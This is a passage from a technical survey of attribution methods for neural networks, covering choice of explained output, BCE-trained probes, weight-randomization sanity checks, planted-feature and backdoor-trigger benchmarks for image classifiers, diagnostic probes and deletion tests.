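If the boat logit leads by 2, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.105. If it leads by 10, the factor is about 0.00005. For the log-probability, the factor is 1 − p, which also shrinks as the lead grows. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) considers this shrinkage the main drawback of explaining probabilities with Grad-CAM. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains logits in language models partly for the same reason.

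The difference between two logits does not change when the same constant is added to every logit, and its gradient has no softmax factor that shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1. However, it requires choosing a class to compare with. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead compare the class being explained with all the others together, giving the most weight to the most probable of them. With two classes, the log-odds equal the logit difference.

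A three-class example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the logits are 3·fur + eyes for a husky, 3·fur for a wolf and 0 for a truck, where "eyes" stands for pale eyes and both features have the value 1. The probabilities are then 72%, 27% and 1%. The table gives gradient×input for "husky".

| Output explained | Fur | Eyes | Changed by a shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Logit minus the average logit | 1 | 0.67 | No |
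| Husky logit minus truck logit | 3 | 1 | No |
| Husky logit minus wolf logit | 0 | 1 | No |
| Probability | 0.03 | 0.20 | No |
| Log-probability | 0.04 | 0.28 | No |
| Log-odds | 0.14 | 1 | No |

Explanations of the probability, log-probability and log-odds all concentrate on the husky's eyes, which distinguish it from a wolf, because "wolf" is the only serious alternative. They give little weight to the fur, which distinguishes the husky from a truck. This helps explain a close decision, but it does not show everything in the photograph that looks like a husky.

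*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar result for heatmaps. Before the final ReLU, a Grad-CAM map of a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and those of the other classes. Such contrasts can separate classes that share features. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), LRP gave almost the same map for both classes on a photograph of a zebra and an African elephant, while a contrastive version highlighted only the zebra for "zebra".

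Subtracting the average logit is an older remedy. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early DeepLIFT paper, observed that a neuron with equal weights to all classes has no effect after softmax, and proposed subtracting the average weight across classes. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, kept this correction and explained logits rather than probabilities because softmax flattens strong evidence. In a two-class model, an input that raises the logit difference from 0 to 5 and one that raises it from 0 to 50 both change the probability by about 0.5. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, centre the logits of language models in the same way. However, the centred logit compares a word with the average word in the vocabulary, and most words are not plausible alternatives.

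Language-model tasks often have an obvious wrong answer to compare with the correct one, such as the other name in a sentence about two people. Arora and colleagues found that the logit difference between the two was generally a better target than cross-entropy for training their masks. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) studies the related task of tracing a prediction back to training documents. It shows that the log-odds, unlike the log-probability, keep a usable gradient for tokens the model predicts confidently.

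A small factor multiplies every score in a single image's gradient map equally, so the relative scores stay the same. The factor matters when someone compares images or when a method averages gradients over several inputs, because inputs on which the network is unsure then count for more. This may explain why Lerma and Lucas saw almost no difference between probability and log-probability in Grad-CAM maps, but a visible one in a variant that averages along a path. IG also averages along a path. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used IG to rank prompt tokens by their influence on a language model's answers, and the rankings for probability and log-probability had a correlation of only 0.47.

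The implementation invariance of IG depends on which output it explains. Two networks with equal probabilities but different logits get the same IG map only if IG explains the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities for path methods and logits for Grad-CAM. Experiments disagree on which output works better. Kim and colleagues found that Spectral IG did better with probabilities in all nine of their settings, but *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that path methods did better with logits and Grad-CAM-style methods with probabilities.

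### One backbone, two probes

One approach changes the output without changing the classifier. The other is to train the classification layer with a loss that is not shift-invariant. Gairola and colleagues studied the second approach in the most detail, using linear classification probes on frozen backbones.

For most attribution methods, a linear probe's map for a class is the sum of the maps for the individual backbone features, weighted by the probe's weights for that class. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore adds the same map to every class's explanation. This is why LRP scored 65.7% with one probe and 11.9% with another that made identical predictions.

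These scores from the grid pointing game are the share of positive attribution that falls in the right cell. For each model, Gairola and colleagues built 500 grids of 3 × 3 images that the model classified correctly and most confidently. A map spread evenly over nine cells scores 11.1%, so the weaker probe is close to chance. A shift in the weights can cause this. Suppose each image activates one feature of its own with value 1, and each class has a weight of 2 on its own feature and −1 on the other eight. All the positive attribution falls in the right cell, so the score is 100%. Adding 10 to every weight makes them 12 and 9, and the score falls to 12/(12 + 8 × 9) = 14%.

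Binary cross-entropy (BCE) removes this freedom. It treats each class as a separate yes/no question and applies a sigmoid function σ, which turns one logit into a probability, instead of a softmax:

BCE = −log σ(z_c) − Σₖ≠c log(1 − σ(zₖ))

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) loss rewards a positive logit for the correct class c and negative logits for the others. On the boat photograph, all three versions of the boat classifier have a cross-entropy loss of 0.13, but their BCE losses are 0.82 for the original, 5.01 with 5·sky added and 1.36 with 3·hull subtracted.

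Gairola and colleagues compared the two losses on ResNet-50 backbones with five kinds of pre-training. MoCov2 trains a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. BYOL and DINO train a network to match the outputs of a teacher version of itself. CLIP trains a network to match images with their captions, and supervised pre-training uses class labels. The table shows grid pointing scores for LRP.

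| Pre-training | Cross-entropy probe | BCE probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 18 |
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 40 |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | 32 |
| Supervised | 9% | 32% | 23 |

These gains are large for a change to one layer. Switching to BCE lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points on the MoCov2, BYOL and DINO backbones and raised it by 0.1 points on the supervised one.

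Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the classification layer is trained matters much more than the pre-training scheme. The LRP scores only partly support this. With cross-entropy probes, MoCov2, BYOL and DINO score almost the same, but with BCE probes, DINO scores 60 points above the supervised backbone. That gap is larger than the effect of switching the loss on any backbone.

### Where the gains are small or missing

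On these conventional ResNets, BCE also improved IG and LIME with every kind of pre-training. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the image. Gradient×input and Grad-CAM improved on the supervised backbone, from 10% to 18% and from 16% to 42% respectively, but not consistently on the self-supervised backbones. With MoCov2 and BYOL, the BCE probe made Grad-CAM maps more diffuse. Both methods improved more consistently on backbones built from B-cos layers, which are designed to be easier to explain.

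Gairola and colleagues attribute the failure of gradient×input to shattered gradients and the failure of Grad-CAM to its tendency to highlight the background. The explanation for gradient×input is plausible, since changing the probe's weights only recombines the maps of the backbone features, and a combination of noisy maps is usually still noisy. LRP avoids this problem because the version in this study used different rules in different layers. With the ε-rule alone, it would have been almost the same as gradient×input in these ReLU networks.

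The gains on vision transformers were smaller and uneven. The next table gives the change in grid pointing score, in percentage points, for three methods on ViT-B/16 backbones. CausalX measures the effects of interventions on the input, CGW1 passes relevance back through the attention layers, and Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers.

| Pre-training | CausalX | CGW1 | Rollout |
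|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | +0.7 | +15.7 | +0.4 |
| DINO | +5.3 | +11.7 | +4.8 |
| MoCov3 | +3.8 | +4.4 | +3.3 |

Only CGW1 shows a clear benefit. Rollout's gains are puzzling because its standard form uses only the attention matrices of the frozen backbone, which are the same for both probes. The gains must come from some other difference in the procedure, so gains of a few points for the other methods deserve caution too. When the researchers measured the share of attribution inside the object's bounding box instead, no gain on these transformers exceeded 2.3 points, and a few scores fell.

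### Probes with more layers

A linear probe can separate classes only with a weighted sum of the features, and self-supervised training doesn't guarantee that any such sum will separate them. Gairola and colleagues therefore also trained probes with two and three layers. The table compares a linear BCE probe with a three-layer B-cos probe on conventional ResNet-50 backbones, using IG.

| Pre-training | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, three layers | Localization, linear | Localization, three layers |
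|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 66.9% | 71.3% | 69% | 83% |
| BYOL | 69.3% | 72.1% | 83% | 85% |
| DINO | 70.6% | 73.1% | 70% | 89% |

Extra layers alone do not account for the better localization. Conventional multi-layer probes also raised accuracy on ImageNet, but their grid pointing scores often fell. On COCO and VOC, whose images can contain several labelled objects, both kinds of probe generally improved the bounding-box score, although Grad-CAM was again the exception. For transformers built from B-cos layers, three-layer B-cos probes raised the grid pointing score by about 3 points.

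### Better explanations or different evidence?

The two equivalent probes make identical predictions, so the gap between their localization scores cannot reflect any difference in the evidence behind those predictions. Localization scores can therefore easily mislead. In the nine-image example, subtracting 10 from every weight brings the score from 14% back to 100% without changing any prediction.

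Training a probe with cross-entropy and training one with BCE produce different classifiers, which may use different features even if their accuracy is similar. BCE penalizes a probe whenever a feature common to many classes raises the wrong logits, which, as Gairola and colleagues say, pushes the probe towards class-specific features. The BCE probe's better maps could therefore show much the same evidence without the shared component, or they could reflect a probe that relies more on the object.

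Deletion tests have not shown which of these readings is correct. When the researchers removed the least important pixels first, the predictions of BCE probes held up better with LRP maps, as expected if the maps are more faithful. Results were mixed for other methods on conventional backbones. The researchers also tested each probe with its own map, so BCE probes would have an advantage if they simply tolerated missing pixels better.

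A related difficulty in Oh and Noh's study is that the heatmaps and the predictions come from different classification heads. They kept a trained softmax classifier for predictions, trained a second, sigmoid head on the same frozen backbone with a version of BCE, and drew the heatmaps from the sigmoid head. On ImageNet, the share of images with both the right class and a well-placed box rose from 37.0% to 44.7% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% on ResNet-50. Even where localization improves, the heatmap's accuracy as an explanation of the prediction depends on how similar the two heads are.

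Comparing explanations of logit differences would help separate the two readings. If the maps for "boat minus car" are nearly the same for a cross-entropy probe and a BCE probe, the gain came mostly from removing the shared component. If they differ, the probes probably rely on different features. Srinivas and Fleuret's approach of testing one network with another's map would also help. If the BCE probe's map identifies the pixels the cross-entropy probe needs better than the cross-entropy probe's own map does, the BCE map would be a more faithful explanation of both probes.

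## Tests with randomized weights, planted features and diagnostic probes

A better localization score does not guarantee a better explanation, as the two probes with identical predictions showed. The correct attributions for an ordinary network are unknown, so researchers create situations in which they know part of the answer. They can randomize a network's weights to destroy what it has learned and check that its explanations change, or train a network to depend on a feature they planted. They can also train a small classifier to read information from the network's layers, which provides separate evidence to compare with an attribution.

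### Randomizing the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute the attribution map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers and compute the map again.
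3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They ran both versions on Inception-v3, which they randomized in 17 stages, and on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their similarity measures included rank correlation (with and without the signs of the attributions) and SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look.

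| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed, even with no learned weights left |
| Gradient×input, IG | The signs changed almost at once, but the object's outline stayed visible |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so it has the same problem. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM cannot help debug a model. They found similar results in networks trained on shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorize its training images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

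The mixed result for gradient×input and IG comes from multiplying by the input. If an image with 80% black pixels (0) and 20% white pixels (1) is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random gradients, both maps are zero on the same 80% of pixels. Their rank correlation is about 0.98 when the signs are ignored and about 0 when they are kept. The outline that survives randomization is therefore mostly the image itself, and whether IG passes the test depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs.

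### Why maps from untrained networks show edges

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation maps look much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no training. They traced the resemblance to convolution and ReLUs, using a network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter, passes the results through ReLUs and sums the outputs. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring ReLUs are active.

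The same thing happens in one dimension. Suppose each ReLU receives 3 times the pixel on its left, minus both its own pixel and the pixel on its right, and that the row below continues unchanged in both directions.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU active? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
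| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 wherever the brightness is constant and differs from 1 only around the edge. The filter is untrained, and the edge appears in the gradient because the pattern of active ReLUs changes there.

In a deep untrained network, plain gradients shatter and lose this structure, but guided backpropagation keeps it, as expected from Nie and colleagues' proof for untrained networks.

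An architecture can also extract useful features before any training. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a short forerunner by the same group, calls the architecture a strong prior. It cites an experiment by Alain and Bengio in which a linear classifier trained on features from an untrained convolutional network misclassified only 2% of MNIST digits. A map that depends on the architecture but not on the weights may therefore reflect something true about how convolutional networks process images, but it cannot show what one particular network learned. It can still be very persuasive, because a viewer who sees a bird's outline may take it as evidence that the network recognized the bird.

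### Objections to the test

Guided backpropagation may have failed partly because of the images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network and a map of an untrained one may both highlight the digit. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) calls the task a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher explains.

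Researchers designed tasks in which the correct saliency map for a trained network should differ from the map for an untrained one. In one task, they divided the classes into two groups, joined a small photograph from each, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one. The plain gradient gave the same result.

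This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It does not show that the method is reliable, because telling the two halves of a picture apart is much easier than showing which part of a bird the network uses. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on example images rather than similarity scores. They concluded that the test might be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

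In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found two further problems with the randomization test after noticing conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly on the test, but when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet images, these methods were better than the gradient, gradient×input and IG at identifying the patches that mattered.

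A method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would get an almost perfect score on the weight-randomization test, because SSIM depends on the covariance between the maps from before and after randomization, which is zero for unrelated noise. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

The other problem is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same:

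- **Ignored features stay ignored.** If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of random weights above them can make the logit respond to it.
- **Strong activations stay influential.** Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the stronger group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%.
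- **Skip connections carry the signal past the damage.** When Binder and colleagues randomized one late convolution in a ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP maps hardly changed.

A method could therefore improve its score by becoming less faithful. The 2019 paper *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* may illustrate this risk. It modifies gradient×input by making the classes compete for each pixel and removing the pixels that the chosen class loses. The modified maps change much more than the original gradient×input maps when the network's weights are randomized. But the winning class at each pixel is largely arbitrary in a randomized network, so the competition may also scatter the map, which by itself lowers the map's similarity to the one from the trained network.

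### Revised randomization tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two replacements that avoid the top-down order, which leaves the lower layers intact.

**Smooth MPRT**, a variant of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT), averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomizes from the bottom layer upwards. With the noise reduced, gradient and SmoothGrad maps from before and after randomization were much more similar than in the original test, while the similarity for guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains some of the gradient's advantage in the original test, but a large gap remained.

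**Efficient MPRT** does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network and measures the relative rise in the entropy H of the attribution values:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

Hedström and colleagues reason that a network with random weights has nothing specific to explain, so its maps should be less orderly. Their test scores an explanation method by the relative rise in the entropy of its maps when the weights are randomized, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this test, the reverse of the original result.

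The entropy comes from a histogram of the attribution values, so moving them to different pixels would not change the score. A map could therefore highlight the wrong object and still score well. In some settings, the ε-rule of LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below random attributions, although by small margins.

To compare the tests, the researchers checked whether each test's scores stayed stable under tiny changes to the images or weights and shifted under large ones. A perfectly reliable test would score 1. Averaged over their sixteen settings, Efficient MPRT scored 0.65, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and the original 0.61, so both variants improved on it only slightly and all three fell well short of 1.

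Every method in the study produced explanations that changed to some degree when the weights were randomized. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether explanations change. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it in roughly this way, reporting that the maps of a new vision transformer change greatly when its weights are randomized.

Passing a weight-randomization test shows only that a method's map depends on the weights, which is also true of a very noisy map. Failing is more informative, but only if the randomization changed the network's behaviour, the comparison kept the signs of the map's values, and trained and untrained networks should give different maps for the task. A method that fails under those conditions should not be used to find out what training taught the network. If two methods both pass, small differences in their similarity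 scores are no reason to prefer either.

### Birds with removable parts

Researchers can randomize a network's weights to detect a map that does not depend on them, but this test doesn't identify which pixels the map should highlight. For that, they build data in which they control the useful features.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen from 2,592 possibilities. A program draws the images, so the researchers can redraw a bird without its beak instead of covering the beak with a grey square. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that fits the remaining parts, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on.

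One of their tests removes each part in turn, records how far the logit falls, and calculates the rank correlation ρ between these drops and the attribution on each part. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, so attributions unrelated to the drops get 0.5. Another test picks two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The map for each species should favour the pair that the species shares with the bird.

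Across 24 combinations of network and explanation method, the most common weakness was ranking the parts by importance, though the methods were usually good at finding the important ones. Discarding the signs of IG's attributions made IG worse at telling species apart, which suggests that negative scores help identify parts that do not belong to a species.

Explanation methods that work with any network scored consistently higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues measured the effect of each part separately for each network, so the networks' use of different parts cannot by itself explain this gap on the part-removal test, but redundancy among the parts could. Tails and wings alone allow 54 combinations, and if the 50 species are a random selection, about two in five should have a tail-wing pair that no other species shares. For those species, a network could ignore the beak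 or use it as a backup.

Removing one part at a time would make a part that the network uses as a backup look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measured importance scores assume the parts act separately, which need not be true of the real network. The parts the network uses may also differ from those the dataset guarantees to be informative.

### Backdoors

A backdoor gives researchers more control over what the network uses. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, added a faint watermark, the trigger, to some training images and relabelled those images as a single target class. The network learned to assign watermarked images to that class. The table gives results for a trigger at 50% visibility. "Trigger success" is the share of watermarked images that the network assigns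 to the target class.

| | Accuracy on clean images, ordinary network | Accuracy on clean images, backdoored network | Trigger success, ordinary network | Trigger success, backdoored network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 92.8% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 97.3% | 97.0% | 0.1% | 100% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 72.4% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

To test an attribution method, the researchers explain the target class on a watermarked image and restore the highest-ranked pixels to their original values. If the method has found the trigger, the network should return to its normal prediction. Restoring the original pixels creates a less artificial image than blacking pixels out. The researchers also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the method's highest-ranked pixels.

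Gradient methods and methods that integrate gradients along a path generally locate the planted trigger better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad. SmoothGrad was among the best, and the path methods were more consistent across datasets. Grad-CAM scored low partly because its coarse cells cannot trace a thin watermark. Surprisingly, a more visible trigger was no easier to locate.

Yang and colleagues argue that the trigger alone causes the change in prediction. The table supports this for the watermark as a whole, because adding it changes the prediction almost every time and the same network classifies clean images normally. But the network may not use every pixel of the watermark. If it responded only to the left half, trigger success would still be 100%, but a perfectly faithful map would have a trigger recall of only 50%. Restoring the two halves separately, and then together, would show whether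 the network relies on only one of them.

A backdoor trigger is a compact, artificial feature that overrides everything else in the image. An explanation method that finds it may still do badly when a network combines dozens of weak clues, as it might when telling a husky from a wolf.

### A digit and a distractor

Planted features can also show that a method measures something other than what the researcher intended. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image has a top block and a bottom block. One block contains a digit that determines the class, and the other contains a pattern that is uninformative about the class. The digit's position varies between images.

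The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image marks places where the digit appears in other images. They also proved that this leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer, on a simplified version of the data. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had gradients that concentrated on the digit.

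A linear model with two pixels per block reproduces the effect:

S = (t₁ − t₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

Let the digit have the pixels (1, 0) and the uninformative pattern (1, 1), and put the digit on top.

| | Top block (digit) | Bottom block (pattern) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient×input | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Sum of gradient×input | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of its absolute values | 1 | 2 |
| Drop in output when the block is set to 0 | 1 | 0 |

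The gradient measures sensitivity, so it correctly shows that the model would respond to a digit in either block, but it doesn't show how much each block contributed to the output. Gradient×input gives the right total for each block, but a heatmap of absolute values would make the irrelevant block look twice as important as the digit.

The value of a planted-feature benchmark depends on how well its answer key matches the question the maps are meant to answer. Before scoring any map, researchers can check the key by removing the planted feature, changing only that feature, and changing the parts assumed to be irrelevant. If the logit responds to those parts, a map that highlights them may be correct.

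### Training a diagnostic probe

Most networks have no planted features, but a diagnostic probe can at least show what information their layers contain. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a boat classifier encodes the presence of water. The steps are simple:

1. Collect photographs and label each one "water" or "no water".
2. Run them through the frozen network and store the layer's activations h.
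3. Train a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the label from h. Only W and b change.
4. Measure its accuracy on photographs that it has not seen.

With enough parameters and examples, a probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself instead of using information the layer already encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that "cat" might always be tag 17. The network has no reason to encode these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which tag.

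A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Suppose a linear probe scores 97% on the real tags and 70% on the random ones, while a larger probe scores 97% and 92%. Their selectivities are 27 and 5 points. The larger probe could have memorized most of its answers, so its 97% is much weaker evidence about what the layer encodes.

Considering selectivity as well as accuracy can change which layer looks most informative. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second layer, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective.

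An untrained copy of the network is a useful second control. Alain and Bengio got 2% error on MNIST with a linear classifier trained on the output of random convolutions, so a probe can separate digits well even when the network has learned nothing. If a probe does equally well on the trained and untrained copies, its accuracy is not evidence of what the network learned.

### Information that is present but unused

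Belinkov's warning that a network may not use the information it encodes applies to selective probes too. For example, suppose a layer has three activations, for hull, water and daylight, and the boat logit is 2·hull. A probe can detect water perfectly from this layer, even though changing the water activation does not affect the logit.

An attribution is meant to show whether the network uses a feature, but it is open to all the errors that depend on architecture. Comparing it with a probe helps narrow down what the attribution could mean. The table continues the boat classifier example, where the attribution is the score that the water in a photograph receives for "boat".

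| Probe for water | Attribution on water | What it suggests | What else could explain it | Ablation that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | High | The network uses water | The network uses something that accompanies water, such as a horizon | Replace the water but keep the horizon, then do the reverse |
| Present | Low | The network encodes water but does not use it for "boat" | Saturation, redundancy or cancellation hides its influence | Remove the water alone, then together with likely backups |
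| Absent | High | The attribution is misleading | The probe cannot read the way the layer encodes water | Replace the water and see whether the logit changes |
| Absent | Low | Water does not matter | Both tools missed it | Replace the water in many photographs, with and without boats |

Mistakes are easiest to make in the second row, because water and a harbour wall could substitute for each other, like the car detector's two wheels.

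The third row can arise from a simple encoding. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and water is present when the two agree. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy does no better than chance, because neither neuron says anything about water on its own. But the next layer can recover the answer exactly with two ReLUs:

½·ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ½·ReLU(−h₁ − h₂)

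A linear probe cannot detect a feature that is 1 when two neurons agree and 0 when they differ. A small nonlinear probe would find it, with a control task to guard against memorization. A failed linear probe therefore rules out only information that a linear classifier can read at that layer.

Researchers can also edit the activations instead of the photograph. If h is the activation vector and u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then h − (u·h)u removes that direction from h. This leaves the image natural, but it can remove too much. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and the logit is the first activation. For h = (3, 4), the edit leaves (0, 0), so the logit falls from 3 to 0. That drop does not prove that the network uses water, because u overlaps with whatever else the first activation represents. Researchers can compare the drop with those caused by removing random directions, and can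 check its cause independently by editing the photograph.

### Diagnostic properties of text explanations

A network's activations can help to test its explanations even without a probe. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared attribution methods on three architectures: a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying film reviews and classifying the sentiment of tweets. The researchers scored each method on five properties:

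- **Human agreement:** the highest-scoring words match those that people marked as important.
- **Confidence indication:** the attributions make it possible to predict how confident the network is.
- **Faithfulness:** masking the highest-scoring words damages the network's performance.
- **Rationale consistency:** two networks whose activations are similar for a text also give it similar explanations.
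- **Dataset consistency:** two texts that produce similar activations in one network also get similar explanations.

Gradient-based methods did best overall across the tasks and architectures. LIME, Shapley value sampling and masking words one at a time took longer to compute and were generally less faithful and less consistent. Plain gradients often do badly on image networks, so these results suggest that the weaknesses of gradients depend on the kind of data as well as on the network.

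Some of the five properties are better evidence than others. High human agreement could mean that a method is accurate, or that it favours words that people find plausible while the network uses others. The two consistency tests avoid that problem, but they compare whole patterns of activation, including information that the network encodes but never uses. For example, a network might classify a review of a western and a review of a musical as positive because both contain the word "superb". The explanations should then be similar, even though the different subjects could produce different activations. Masking the words a method selects tests more directly whether the prediction depends on them, provided that the network still behaves normally on a text with missing words.

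## Deletion tests and the problem of comparing different models

The most common test of faithfulness is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, for example by masking words. If the ranking is correct, deleting them should change the output quickly.

### How the test works

For a single input, the test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by attribution.
2. Delete the top feature, for example by painting pixels grey or replacing a word with a mask token.
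3. Record the output, delete the next feature as well, and continue.
4. Summarize the resulting curve as one number.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a model with four features, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

The correct order is x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃. Deleting the features in that order takes the output from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The average of these four outputs, 0.25, is the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. The average drop, 0.75, is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), where higher is better:

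AOPC = (1/N) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without its top k features)]

The deletion test began as pixel flipping, which inverted single black-and-white pixels. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* extended it to photographs by filling 9 × 9 patches with random values, and stopped after 100 patches, or about 16% of the image. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) added the insertion test, which restores the top-ranked pixels to a blurred image.

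For text, *ERASER* (2019) defines two scores. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The benchmark averages each score over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

### Deleted inputs are unlike the training data

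A photograph with greyed-out pixels is unlike anything in the training set, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the deleted pixels mattered. To test this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same damage reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information remained.

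Their remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. By this measure, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Squaring noisy gradient maps before averaging them did much better, while ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages them without squaring, did worse than a single map.

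However, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. Suppose a boat classifier relies entirely on hulls. A faithful map highlights the hull, ROAR deletes it, and a new network trained on the altered images learns to recognize boats by their sails. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

The experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR has a related weakness. They fitted a linear model to data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. When they deleted the other 12 first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining, accuracy fell only when the informative four began to disappear. They took this as evidence that the test without retraining was wrong. But all 16 features also contained the same random noise, and a least-squares model generally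 uses the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four, so deleting them makes the original model less accurate.

Another solution is to train the explained network on incomplete inputs, as *FunnyBirds* did with birds that had missing parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness, which requires an attribution to predict the effects of changes included in the model's training. This solution isn't possible for someone who has to explain an existing network without retraining it.

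### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining creates a further problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the hole is always on the correct side. The new network can use the hole's position to classify the image, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

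In a test of how much masks reveal, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

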